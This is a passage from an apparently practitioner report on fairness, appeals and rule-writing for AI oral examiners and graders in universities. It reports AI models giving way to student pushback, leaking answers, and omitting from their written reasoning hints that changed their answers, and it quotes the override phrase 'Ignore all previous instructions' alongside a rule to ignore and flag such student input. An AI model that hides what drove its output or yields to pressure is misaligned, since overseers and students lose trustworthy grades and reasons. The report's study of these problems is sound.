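- **Score difference by group:** D(g) = average of (S − H) in group *g*
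- **Difference at equal ability:** C(g, h) = average of (S − H) among students in group *g* whose human score is *h*

On each measure, a grader is fair if the result is the same for every group. The human score stands in for ability.

The measures can disagree. Suppose groups X and Y have ten students each, and human examiners give everyone either 4 or 8 out of 10. In X, eight students get an 8 and two get a 4. In Y it is the other way round. Three imaginary graders each fail a different measure:

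| Grader | Accuracy, E | Score difference, D | Difference at equal ability, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: turns every 4 into a 5 and every 8 into a 7 | 1 for both | **−0.6 for X, +0.6 for Y** | None |
| Stereotyping: gives each student the group's average, 7.2 or 4.8 | 2.56 for both | 0 for both | **X gets 2.4 marks more** |
| Erratic: always right about X; one mark too high or too low, equally often, for Y | **0 for X, 1 for Y** | 0 for both | None |

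The cautious grader ignores group membership, but group X still loses marks on average because more of its students are at the top. A test based on average scores does not catch the stereotyping grader, which ignores what students say.

Loukina and colleagues found the same conflicts in data from a real English speaking test, taken by 4,452 people with six first languages. One simulated grader used the human score plus random noise and had no information about language. Its gaps still exceeded the 0.10 limit for German speakers (−0.13) and Japanese speakers (+0.11), because German speakers had mostly high scores and Japanese speakers mostly low ones. In a sample where every group had the same spread of human scores, the gaps fell below 0.02. Another simulated grader used only the test-taker's home country and the country where they took the test. First language explained 0.2% of the variation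 in its errors overall, but 20.7% when test-takers of equal ability were compared.

Improving fairness on one measure can worsen it on another. The researchers removed 43 of the real scoring program's 77 speech features, choosing those that varied most with first language among speakers of equal ability. The share of variation in errors explained by first language fell from 6.2% to 3.0% at equal ability, but rose from 1.7% to 4.5% overall. A program can satisfy all three measures if it matches the human scores perfectly or if every group has the same spread of scores, but a real course can rarely count on either.

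Students on a course compete for the same grades, so the difference between groups at equal ability should come first. Accuracy matters too, because a group with noisier marks will have more undeserved fails near the pass mark. The overall difference matters most when a course switches from human to AI grading and people compare the new marks with the old ones.

### When the human marks are biased

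All three measures treat the human score as correct. Suppose two students both deserve 7, but human examiners take a mark off one of them for her accent. A machine that copies the examiners gives 7 and 6 and passes every test, while a machine that gives both students 7 appears to favour the student with the accent. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which an automated writing scorer did copy human markers' bias against English learners.

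Random error in human marks causes a different problem. In the speaking test, two human raters' scores correlated at only 0.66, which is below the limit for machines. German speakers averaged 3.35 out of 4 and Japanese speakers 2.29. If one of each scores 3, the German speaker has probably been a little unlucky and the Japanese speaker a little lucky. The expected difference in their real ability is

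(1 − reliability) × difference between group averages = 0.34 × 1.06 = 0.36 points

if the reliability of 0.66 holds within each group. Even a perfect grader would then seem to favour German speakers by about a third of a point at equal human scores. The real scoring program's gap was 0.49 points, so random error could explain much of it.

Having several people mark each exam reduces random error and lets a course estimate the true scores that Casabianca and colleagues recommend. It does not remove a prejudice that the markers share. To counter that, they can mark transcripts without names or audio, although grammar and dialect may still reveal a student's background. A course can also compare the scores with an independent measure, such as degree grades. If one group gets lower viva marks than other students with the same degree average, the gap needs investigating, though the cause could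 be nerves, and the degree grades may be biased too.

### What studies of AI graders have found

The clearest evidence of a group difference concerns first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on human-scored essays, on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. The model's agreement with ETS's raters, who had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, was 0.702, just above the usual threshold. But among essays in the same band, the model scored those by German speakers 0.55 standard deviations above average and those by Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below. It placed 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

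The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this. The model had trained on 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet it scored one group low and the other slightly high. But the bands are wide, so German speakers may have written better essays within each band, and Gayed cannot tell how much of the gap is bias.

Teachers are more likely to give a general-purpose model a rubric and a few examples than to train one. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o this way on 5,592 essays by US school students, using the three measures above. Gender made almost no difference, explaining less than 1% of the variation in errors wherever the effect was significant. First language mattered more. GPT-4o showed bias whether or not it correctly identified a student's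 language background from their writing, but across all the essays the bias was stronger when it did. Among the students it identified correctly, first language explained 2.0% of the variation in accuracy, 5.5% of the overall difference and 9.3% of the difference at equal ability. Its scores for the non-native speakers in this group were also further from the human scores, by an average of 0.21 points on a six-point scale.

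This does not prove that recognising a non-native speaker made GPT-4o grade less accurately, because the students it recognised may have been those whose English differed most from a native speaker's. GPT-4o's guesses about who was a native speaker were right about 82% of the time, less than the 90% it would have scored by calling everyone a native speaker. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier test of GPT-4 on short essays that found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

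Group differences may be smaller when the content of an answer matters more than its style. Guo and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to grade short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. On questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, human markers scored the learners 0.539 points lower than other students on a 0-to-2 scale, and BERT scored them 0.543 points lower.

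The study found no significant difference on questions with about 1,000 learners' answers either, but there were only five such questions, too few for the statistical test to reach the usual 5% level whatever the data. On questions with about 200 learners' answers, a model trained only on learners shrank the gap from 0.49 to 0.14 but was right only 54% of the time. A small gap between groups can mean that the grader is not telling strong answers from weak ones.

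Like a science test, an economics viva should reward content, but its answers are longer and their style is more noticeable. The California result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether oral exam scores are fair across groups.

Evidence on ethnicity and dialect is thinner. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated notable gaps between machine and human scores for some demographic groups taking the GRE, but the automated scorer predates today's language models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT scored a single essay higher when told that the student was white rather than Black. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews a larger study in which ChatGPT 3.5, now long out of date, changed its scores in response to labels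 for race and social class. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favored standard American English even when continuing a text written in African American English. It did not test grading, but a model with that preference could mistake dialect for error.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) finds that speech recognition still makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In a spoken exam, this difference would add to any bias in the grading.

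### When the examiner questions groups differently

An AI examiner can also be unfair before anyone grades the exam. Suppose two students give the same half-right answer. The examiner asks one of them, "Can you say more?", and she completes the answer. It moves on from the other, who could have done the same. The AI grader and a human marker reading the transcripts both give them 8 and 5, because those scores match what each student showed. All three fairness measures are zero, and re-marking the exam would not reveal the problem.

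No published study has shown an AI examiner scoring a particular group unfairly, but related findings give reason to check. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of nine models that adjusted the difficulty of their explanations to students' backgrounds, and *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites evidence that models choose learning content based on stereotypes about race, gender, disability or income. Leaving the student's name out of the prompt only partly protects against this, because a model may infer the student's background from their language.

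Comparing the average difficulty of each group's questions would be misleading, because an adaptive examiner is supposed to ask stronger students harder ones. The comparison has to be between answers of the same quality:

1. **Rate the answers.** Reviewers score each answer without seeing the follow-up, the final mark or the student's identity.
2. **Label the follow-ups.** Other reviewers, or software they have checked, record whether the examiner probed, hinted, challenged or moved on. They also record how hard the next question was and whether it contained several questions at once.
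3. **Compare the groups.** For answers of the same quality on the same topic, staff work out how often each group received each kind of follow-up.

Suppose the examiner gave a hint after 60 of 100 half-right answers in one group and 45 of 100 in another. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but several will come from the same student. The true interval is therefore wider, and the analysis has to allow for repeated answers from the same student.

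The scoring determines whether a missing hint harms the student. At Northwestern, students lose marks when they get a hint, but the hint gives those who are stuck a chance to earn the rest, so staff there should look at both effects. In an exam without hints, neutral probes matter most because they let students improve an answer without losing marks.

The exam's first follow-up question gives the cleanest comparison between groups, particularly if everyone starts with the same topic. Later answers depend on how the examiner has already treated the student. In systems like Bar-Ilan's, where a live score sets the difficulty of the next question, staff should test both that score and the final grade for group differences.

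### How many students a test needs

Fairness is hard to test when groups are small. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) scored 90-second role-plays by English learners from ten Asian first-language groups. The correlation with human scores ranged from 0.40 for one group to 0.94 for another, but each group had only 4 to 20 speakers. That is too few to support any guarantee of fairness, as the paper notes.

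The number needed for the 0.10 limit is easy to work out. Convert the machine and human scores to standard deviations from the class average, so that each has a variance of 1. If they correlate at *r*, the gap between a student's two scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2*r*. For a group of *n* students whose scores vary about as much as the rest of the class's, the standard error of the average gap is

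SE = √(2(1 − r) / n)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a group of 8 students, the standard error is √(0.4/8), or about 0.22. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or ±0.44, which is more than four times the 0.10 limit. An unbiased grader would appear to break the limit by chance about 65% of the time.

To narrow the interval to ±0.10, the group needs 1.96² × 0.4 / 0.10², or about 154 students. The number depends heavily on how well the scores correlate:

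| Correlation between machine and human scores | Interval with 8 students | Students needed for ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ±0.54 | 231 |
| 0.8 | ±0.44 | 154 |
| 0.9 | ±0.31 | 77 |

The 154 students are a minimum. If the grader's true gap were exactly 0.10, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 314 students. If the observed gap were 0.05, the interval would have to shrink to ±0.05 to stay within the 0.10 limit, which would take about 615 students.

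These numbers are for each group, so if a tenth of students belong to the group, a course needs about 1,540 students to include 154 of them. People must also mark the exams. If two examiners each mark all 154 transcripts at ten minutes per transcript, they would spend about 51 hours in total.

### What a small course can do

A course of about 37 students with 8 in the group of interest would need 20 semesters to reach 154 students from that group. Pooling data with other courses that use the same software makes more sense. More than 1,000 students have already taken exams on NYU Stern's platform, so a group that makes up a fifth of them would be large enough if examiners marked their transcripts.

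Pooling works only if students are compared within each course. Otherwise, if one department's AI grader is harsh and many of its students are international, a difference between departments will look like bias against international students. The courses should also agree on how to define the groups. Very broad categories can hide differences. In Gayed's data, "European languages" combines German speakers, at +0.55, with Italian speakers, at −0.01.

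If the courses keep the transcripts and human marks, with students' permission, they can test each software update's grading on the same exams without paying examiners again. Old transcripts can't show how a new model would question students, so its questioning has to be tested in new exams.

Students should be able to report their background voluntarily, and the software should hide it from the examiner and the graders. Courses should pool their totals or anonymised records, because in a class with only two speakers of a language, even their average score may identify them.

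Until pooled results exist, a small course can still look for large problems. With 8 students, a gap of half a standard deviation would stand out, but a gap of 0.10 would not. Staff should publish the interval with the gap, and should not describe a non-significant result as proof of fairness. They can also read every exam in the smallest groups and compare the follow-ups with those other students received after similar answers. Eight transcripts are too few for statistics, but they may be enough to show that the examiner kept interrupting a student or never gave them a second chance.

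## Contested questions and contested grades

Comparing groups of students will not catch a mistake that affects only one student. That student may be the only person to notice it, during the exam when a question makes no sense or afterwards when they see their grade.

### When a student objects to a question

Some objections take a sentence or two to resolve. In an engineering exam at Northwestern, a student had taken the positive direction from an arrow in the diagram, while the examiner assumed positive meant to the right. Mikhelson reports that a very short exchange settled it. On a written paper, the student might have lost marks and had to request a regrade. When a student states a workable assumption, the examiner should accept it and continue from there.

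Objections that a question contains an error or is outside the syllabus are harder to handle. The examiner is a poor judge of these objections because it may not recognise a fault in a question it has just written, and if it gives in easily, it will abandon good questions. Mikhelson's examiner therefore accepts the objection, flags it for the instructor and asks a different question.

In his simulated economics exam, the examiner asks the student to calculate a rise in national unemployment from the effects of a minimum wheat price, using the Phillips curve. The student replies that the curve is about inflation across the whole economy and doesn't apply. After the exam, the instructor chooses one of four rulings. This question was worth 12 points:

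| Ruling | When it applies | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Student correct | The examiner made a mistake | 12 |
| Valid confusion | The question was sound but badly worded | 12 |
| Partial evasion | The question was sound, and the student avoided it after some attempt | 6 |
| Complete evasion | The student was dodging the question or did not know the answer | 0 |

Until the instructor rules, the software treats the objection as a skip and adds 12 points to its hidden record of missed points. Otherwise, students could keep objecting until they got an easy question.

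When a student's objection is right, its effect on their mark depends on the instructor. The section is worth 15 marks, and questioning stops when earned and missed points together reach 18. The objection uses up 12 of these points, so the student gets one more question. If the instructor upholds the objection, the 12 points count as earned, and a good answer to the last question brings the student to the maximum of 15. If the instructor wrongly rejects it, the student loses most of the section's marks and cannot go back for another question.

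A second objection of the same value would end the section. If both objections were right, the student would receive 15 out of 15 without having answered anything. If both were wrong, the student would receive zero, even if they sincerely believed the topics were outside the syllabus.

Mikhelson justifies full credit by arguing that spotting an error proves advanced understanding. That is reasonable for the student who explained what the Phillips curve is about. But a student who correctly says "we didn't cover this" has shown only that they know the syllabus. It would be fairer to leave the first question a student objects to out of the running total, ask a full replacement question, and let the instructor decide later whether the original should count. Later objections could still count as skips, which would limit abuse.

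The examiner should give the same reply whether or not the objection seems right: "I've recorded your objection for staff to check. Here's another question." Arguing could give away the answer, and agreeing could confirm a misunderstanding.

Other students may have been asked the same faulty question and tried to answer it. When an instructor confirms an error, Mikhelson's software creates a rule that protects everyone who faced the same false premise, including those who lacked the confidence to object. He does not specify how it adjusts their scores. The simplest method is to drop the question unless it helped the student. The same error can appear in differently worded questions, so the software should search for the premise (here, that the Phillips curve applies to the wheat market) and have a person check the matches. A student who ran out of chances because of the faulty question should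 get another chance.

### When the examiner shows the wrong work

An exam on submitted work can also go wrong if the software loads someone else's files. At Bar-Ilan, when a student reports this, the software shows a screen acknowledging the complaint and ends the exam. It then saves the transcript and session details, emails staff, and locks the student's account until a person has reviewed the case. Sarne and colleagues found that this procedure worked in testing, but no student needed it in 546 sittings.

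Staff can check such a complaint quickly, because the system fetches the files from the student's own repository and students cannot change them after the deadline. The lock stops students from using a false complaint to get new questions, but it also makes a student with a genuine complaint wait. The course should set a time limit for the review, such as two working days, and the new exam should not count as a second attempt.

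A student who says "I didn't write this" may mean that the software has loaded the wrong program, or that a teammate or a chatbot wrote one line of the submitted program. The examiner should therefore ask, "Are these the files you submitted?" before ending the exam.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer has to be able to reconstruct the exam after the grade is released. Bar-Ilan's record contains the code, the full transcript, the examiner's score for each answer, and the output of both grading programs. It also shows which model handled each step and the random seed that determined which topics the examiner could choose from. Illinois keeps the evaluator's assessment after every message and the guidance it sent to the interviewer, so a reviewer can see whether a hint came from that guidance. If an instructor changes a grade, the software logs the change and who made it.

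The record of a spoken exam must include the audio, because the student may dispute the transcript. Bar-Ilan deleted its camera recordings after a week, although teaching assistants decided appeals only after the exam period. This caused no problems because students had typed their answers. A course that holds spoken exams should keep the audio until it has decided every appeal.

Students need the record too. Bar-Ilan sent transcripts to students who asked for them. Northwestern gives every student a marked-up transcript and lets them appeal the level given to any answer by explaining in writing why it deserves a higher one. The levels depend on whether the answer contains relevant facts and connects them, which Mikhelson argues is easier to settle than whether it shows "analysis".

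### Why a later explanation is weaker evidence

If a student asks why an answer scored 3 out of 5, a language model can reread the transcript and write a convincing reason. But that reason is a new argument rather than a record of how the model reached the score, and the model could probably defend a 2 or a 4 just as convincingly.

The reasons a model gives while it is working are better evidence, but they can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's explanation of a score is complete.

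A reviewer should therefore rely on what they can check, which includes the student's words, the rubric, the score for each answer and the arithmetic. NYU's grading models must supply quotations, which are useful because anyone can find them in the transcript. But quotations don't show what a model overlooked, so the reviewer still has to read the whole exam. If the software writes an explanation after the grade, it should label that explanation as new and keep it separate from the original reasons.

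### What the examiner may say about the grade

At Illinois, students saw their grade and feedback as soon as they finished, and could keep chatting. According to Challen and Zilles, a handful did, mostly to ask what the grades meant (one asked about S, which stood for "satisfactory") or whether they could try again.

An examiner can safely answer questions like these. It can also show the student the rubric, the recorded reasons and the calculation, and explain how to appeal. If the student says the grade is wrong, the examiner should reply, "I can't change or defend the grade, but I can send your reasons to a member of staff."

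If the examiner defended the grade, it might be defending a wrong result, and the student, who has less practice at arguing, might drop a good appeal. Changing the grade would also be unfair. The tutoring models described earlier sometimes gave way when a student pushed back, and an examiner with the same weakness would give extra marks to students who pleaded or insisted but not to those who accepted their grade quietly.

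The drawback is that obvious mistakes take longer to fix. If the software adds up the marks wrongly or loses an answer, a student should not have to wait weeks for a panel. The examiner can flag such errors as urgent, and a member of staff can approve the correction the same day.

### How many students have appealed

| Deployment | Graded exams | Requests for a change | Successful | What was at stake |
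|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 73 | 2 | 0 | Final exam |
| Illinois | 40 | 0 | None to decide | Nothing |
| Bar-Ilan | 461 | 23 | 16, two of them in part | Grade for a course exercise |

Mikhelson gives no figures for objections or appeals at Northwestern.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that both NYU requests failed because the evidence from the transcript was "too specific to dispute". That may be right, but specific evidence can also discourage students from disputing a wrong deduction. Students at Illinois had no reason to complain, since the live grades did not count and the later re-marking suggested that they were too generous. Appeals rarely reveal generous grading, because few students contest a grade that is too high.

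Bar-Ilan provides the best evidence that students often leave grading mistakes unchallenged. Of the 148 students who wrongly lost code points on the third exercise because of the faulty staff file, only 13 (about 9%) appealed about it. If NYU students were equally unlikely to appeal, and the models had marked ten of them too low, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the ten appealed.

Five of the Bar-Ilan appeals contested the oral score, and staff upheld all five. Sarne and colleagues note that these appeals changed about 1% of oral scores, but the true share of wrong scores could be much higher. If only 9% of students with a wrong oral score appealed, five successful appeals would imply about 57 wrong scores, or 12% of the total. That estimate is probably too high, because the code error lowered each student's final grade by less than two points, and students are more likely to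 appeal when they have more to gain. The teaching assistants may also have been lenient.

Students at Bar-Ilan could also ask for a retake, which was easier than appealing, and staff granted every request. Over the three exercises, 54 students retook an exam and 21 appealed. A course should therefore publish its appeal figures alongside the number of retakes and the results of checks on randomly chosen exams.

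### What makes human review real

A person who reviews a grade may simply agree with the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, even when there is evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

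Reading a transcript is a different task, but a reviewer who reads the AI's grade and reasons first faces the same temptation. The NYU instructor who came to agree with the stricter models' deductions may have noticed real weaknesses in the answers, or may have deferred to a confidently worded argument.

The reviewer should therefore mark the disputed answers using the transcript, the rubric and any submitted work, and record a score with reasons before opening the AI's assessment. They should then explain any difference between the two. This takes longer than checking the AI's reasons and isn't necessary for a simple arithmetic error, but it is the only way to get an independent second opinion when the dispute is about the quality of an answer.

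Reviewers also need authority to change a grade without asking the person who set up the software. At Northwestern, the instructor supplies the examples that teach the software how to grade, reviews its results and decides appeals. An instructor whose examples were too strict will probably find the resulting grades reasonable, so a colleague should decide appeals that challenge the grading standard.

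Reviewers also need enough time for each appeal. If a department allows only a few minutes, the review will be little more than a formality. Bar-Ilan received about 50 appeals per 1,000 graded exams, which would take about 33 hours to read and decide at 40 minutes each.

### Rights to human review and explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A grade that stops a student from progressing or graduating would probably have such an effect, but an ungraded practice exam would not. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or other legislation authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest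 the decision.

At Bar-Ilan, nobody reviewed a grade before the system recorded it. If a university in the EU did the same for an important exam, Article 22 would probably apply. It would probably still apply if a lecturer approved hundreds of grades without reading them, because European regulators' guidance requires meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. The Act permits more automated decisions but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

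*EU AI Act Article 86* adds a right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The right applies to most kinds of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

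It is not entirely clear when this right took effect, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems of this type apply only from 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A university could still argue that the right has no effect before December 2027, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Chapter III. The university would be wiser to give explanations now, since the records needed for a fair appeal already contain most of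 the information.

In England, students can rarely overturn a mark just by arguing that their work deserved a better one. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, from considering the part of a complaint that concerns *academic judgement*. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess academics. The OIA can still consider whether the university followed its procedures, whether there was bias, and whether the facts were right.

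A student therefore has weak grounds for complaining to the OIA that an answer deserved a 4, but strong grounds for complaining that the software left out the word "not" or that the examiner asked about another student's code. A university's own appeal process can be more generous, and it should be for AI grades. The OIA treats academic judgement as a matter that requires an academic expert's opinion. If no academic has read the exam, the university will find it hard to say whose judgement the grade represents. It is also unclear how a court would treat such a grade, which is another reason to have an academic read the exam whenever a student disputes the mark.

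### Correcting grades for students who did not appeal

A reviewer who finds an error needs to check whether it could have affected other students. A garbled sentence may affect only one student, but a faulty topic or a badly worded instruction to the grader can lower dozens of marks. If only the students who appealed had their grades corrected, others with equally good answers would be left with lower marks.

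Bar-Ilan handled this well. After the 13 appeals about the faulty file, the course added 7 points to the code score of all 148 students affected. The code counts for a quarter of the course grade, so each student's grade rose by 1.75 points before rounding. Staff left the system's original scores in the record and corrected the course grades separately, so a later reviewer can still see what went wrong.

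Staff can find the affected students more easily when the software stores a reason for every deduction. They can search for the same reason across the class, then read a sample of the matches to check that the error is the same. An instructor's change before publication makes the software regrade the whole class, but Mikhelson does not say whether a successful appeal does too. If it does, staff should approve the new marks before students see them, because regrading could lower marks that students have already received.

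Deciding whether to lower a published grade is harder. Students may have made plans based on it, and they will be less willing to report errors if doing so could lower their classmates' grades. On most courses it makes sense to raise grades that were too low and leave those that were too high. A nursing exam on emergency drug doses is different, because a student who passed by mistake could harm a patient. The university should ask that student to retake the exam and explain that the error was its own.

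## Writing the examiner's rules and training a model to follow them

Staff can correct a wrong grade after an exam, but they can't give the student another try at a question the examiner has spoiled. To prevent such mistakes, staff need rules precise enough that anyone reading the transcript can tell whether the examiner broke them, such as the NYU rule against asking two questions in one turn. The instruction from Ipeirotis and Rizakos to be "warm but rigorous" is too vague, because two readers could easily disagree about whether the examiner followed it.

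### One rule, from principle to test

The rule "do not supply the answer" is meant to ensure that students get credit only for what they knew before the examiner said it. As an instruction, it is too vague, because most leaks give away only part of an answer. Staff can apply a more precise rule based on the rubric: until a question is closed, the examiner must not state or imply any point that earns marks, unless the student has already made it.

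One Bar-Ilan topic is about a line of code that splits a program into several processes by calling a function named *fork*. The function returns −1 if the operating system cannot create the new process. Suppose the rubric gives one mark for knowing that the call can fail, one for knowing how the program detects the failure, and one for saying what the student's own program would do next. So far, the student has said only that the line creates new processes.

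| Examiner's next message | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Please take me through what this line does, step by step." | Yes | It contains none of the three points |
| "What value does the call return?" | Only if the course allows hints | It shows the student where to look |
| "What happens if the call fails?" | No | It gives away the first point |
| "So your program would carry on even after a −1?" | No | It gives away all three, and the student only has to agree |
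| "You said the call can fail. How would your program find out?" | Yes, if the student did say so | The student made the point first |

Many instructors would naturally ask "What happens if the call fails?", which tells the student that the call can fail. The rule allows this question only if the course gives no mark for knowing that, so staff have to list the points that earn marks before anyone can apply the rule.

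A model can also learn things from a prompt's examples that the writers did not intend. The NYU prompt illustrates the one-question rule with a sample exchange, but the examiner's second turn begins with "Good", so the example also demonstrates praise. Another instruction tells the examiner to simplify things for a student who is lost: "Let's frame this as an A/B test. What's your control?" An A/B test compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, and designing one is among the five things the NYU rubric scores. The instruction would suit a tutor, but in this exam it gives lost students part of an answer that earns marks.

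The rule needs a few exceptions. The examiner may use words that the approved question requires, and it may read out a plainer wording that staff have approved. It may also supply a fact once the student has lost the marks for it.

To test the rule, a reviewer reads each examiner message alongside the conversation so far, the list of points and the approved wordings. The message fails if it reveals a point the student has not made and no exception applies. It also fails if the student could earn a mark just by agreeing with it. When a message fails, staff should remove the leaked point from the total, since the student may have known it and has lost the chance to show it.

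### What triggers each response

Most other rules can be written as a trigger and a response. The table combines the procedures that Sarne and colleagues built at Bar-Ilan with the recommendations made so far.

| Trigger | Required response | Forbidden response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student asks to hear the question again | Repeat it word for word | Paraphrase it | Program code |
| Student asks for a hint | Follow the course's hint policy | Improvise a hint | Staff, before the exam |
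| Student submits nothing, or something unrelated | Ask once more, then move on | Keep asking | Code counts the attempts |
| Student asks for a different question | Offer one of the same difficulty, once | Offer an easier one | Code |
| Student asks "Am I right?" | Give the standard neutral reply | Praise, correct or express doubt | Staff write the reply |
| Student objects to a question | Record the objection and ask another question | Argue or agree | Instructor, afterwards |
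| Student asks for extra time because of a disability | Stop the clock and contact staff | Ask for a diagnosis | Staff |
| Student types instructions to the software | Ignore them, continue and flag them | Obey, accuse or deduct marks | Staff |
| Student says the work on screen is not theirs | Confirm which files they mean, then stop | Continue with the wrong files | Staff |
| Student says they cannot continue | Stop, save the answers and alert staff | Ask another question or compute a grade | Staff arrange a new exam |

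The examiner's main job here is to recognise the trigger. This can be difficult because a message such as "I can't do this" might mean that the student is panicking or that they don't know the answer. Staff should therefore write examples of messages that count as each trigger and of messages that come close but don't count.

### When two rules conflict

Sometimes two rules call for different responses. A course can settle most of these conflicts with a fixed order of priority:

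1. Safety comes first, because no exam result justifies harming a student.
2. Approved accommodations come next. They have to outrank equal treatment, because applying the usual silence limit to a student who stammers creates the very disadvantage that the accommodation should remove.
3. Equal treatment means that students get the same number of follow-ups and the same kinds of help.
4. Gathering evidence means asking whatever best shows what the student understands, within those limits.
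5. Courtesy decides between responses that are otherwise equally good.

An examiner that puts equal treatment above evidence may miss that a hesitant student understands the topic, when one more question might have revealed it. But if the examiner could exceed the limit whenever a student seemed promising, it would be choosing who gets extra chances.

In one hard case, a student whose accommodation is plainer wording on request doesn't understand the question "What are the possible outcomes of this call?" Staff have approved no second wording, and the only simpler version the model can find, "What happens if the call fails?", gives away a mark. The examiner should set the question aside without penalty and ask one that has an approved plain version. Accommodations outrank equal treatment, which seems to favour rewording the question, but an accommodation must not change what the exam measures,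 so it doesn't entitle the student to part of the answer.

In another, a student halfway through a strong answer types, "I'm panicking, but please don't stop the exam." Bar-Ilan's rule would end the exam immediately. That protects the student from further pressure, but it overrides a clear request and may add to the distress. The examiner can put safety first without ending the exam. It should stop the clock and offer a break before asking for more evidence. The break gives the student extra time to think about the question they were answering, so if they want to continue, the examiner can preserve equal treatment by replacing that question with a new one of the same difficulty. If the student then says they can't go on, the exam ends.

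### Where to put a rule

| Place | What it suits | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Anything software can do or check without understanding the answer | Drawing topics, counting follow-ups, replaying a question, sending a fixed reply | Applies the rule even where it makes no sense |
| Platform settings | Timing, voice and permissions | Silence limit, speaking speed, who releases grades | The defaults may not suit exams |
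| Prompt | Judgements specific to the course | What counts as an attempt, when to follow up | The model sometimes ignores it |
| Training | Habits that every exam needs and that prompts fail to produce | Probing without leading | Costly, and hard to inspect or change |

A course should start at the top of the table and move down only when it has to. NYU's instruction against asking several questions at once worked much better once code enforced it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concluded that prompts are necessary but not sufficient in long conversations. They add that the developers of Socratic Mind noticed the same drift and planned to fix it in the prompt, which NYU's experience suggests won't be enough.

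Checks written in code can still give wrong results if the test is too crude. A program that counted question marks to catch double questions would miss "Tell me your main metric and how you'd measure it", which asks two things without a question mark, and would reject "Why? What made you choose it?", which is really one question. Judging whether a follow-up is leading is even harder.

Staff need fewer rules if they limit the information they give the examiner. The Illinois interviewer did not have the reference answers. In NYU Stern's *Viva*, the current version of the NYU software, the instructions for each part of the exam contain only that part's topic, so the examiner has no list of later topics to reveal. A default setting in the same software keeps people in charge of grades by hiding them from students until the instructor releases them.

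The rule against supplying answers needs to be enforced in more than one of these places. Code can block exact terms from the model answer, and the prompt can explain the rule with examples. Paraphrased answers will still get through, so this rule is the best candidate for training.

### Why helpful models make poor examiners

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly by training it to produce the kinds of replies that people, or other models, prefer when comparing several. In everyday use, someone who asks a chatbot to repeat itself often wants a clearer version, someone who sounds worried usually welcomes reassurance, and someone who asks for an answer wants to get one. A model that has learned these habits, which have a similar origin to sycophancy, will rephrase exam questions, praise weak answers and give away good ones.

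A university can use a prompt to ask the model to suspend these habits for one conversation. It needs to know how much authority the prompt has before deciding how much to rely on it.

### How a university's instructions rank

Developers publish documents describing how their models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

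| Level | Where the instructions come from | In an AI exam |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; nobody else can override them | Bans on the most serious harms |
| System | OpenAI | Rules for a particular product or age group |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | The exam rules written by the university or its supplier |
| User | The person in the conversation | The student's requests |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context can override | Matters of style, such as not swearing |

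An instruction not to reveal answers therefore outranks a student's request for one. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a developer tells the model to give an algebra student hints but not the solution, and the student types "Ignore all previous instructions". The model should still follow the developer's instruction.

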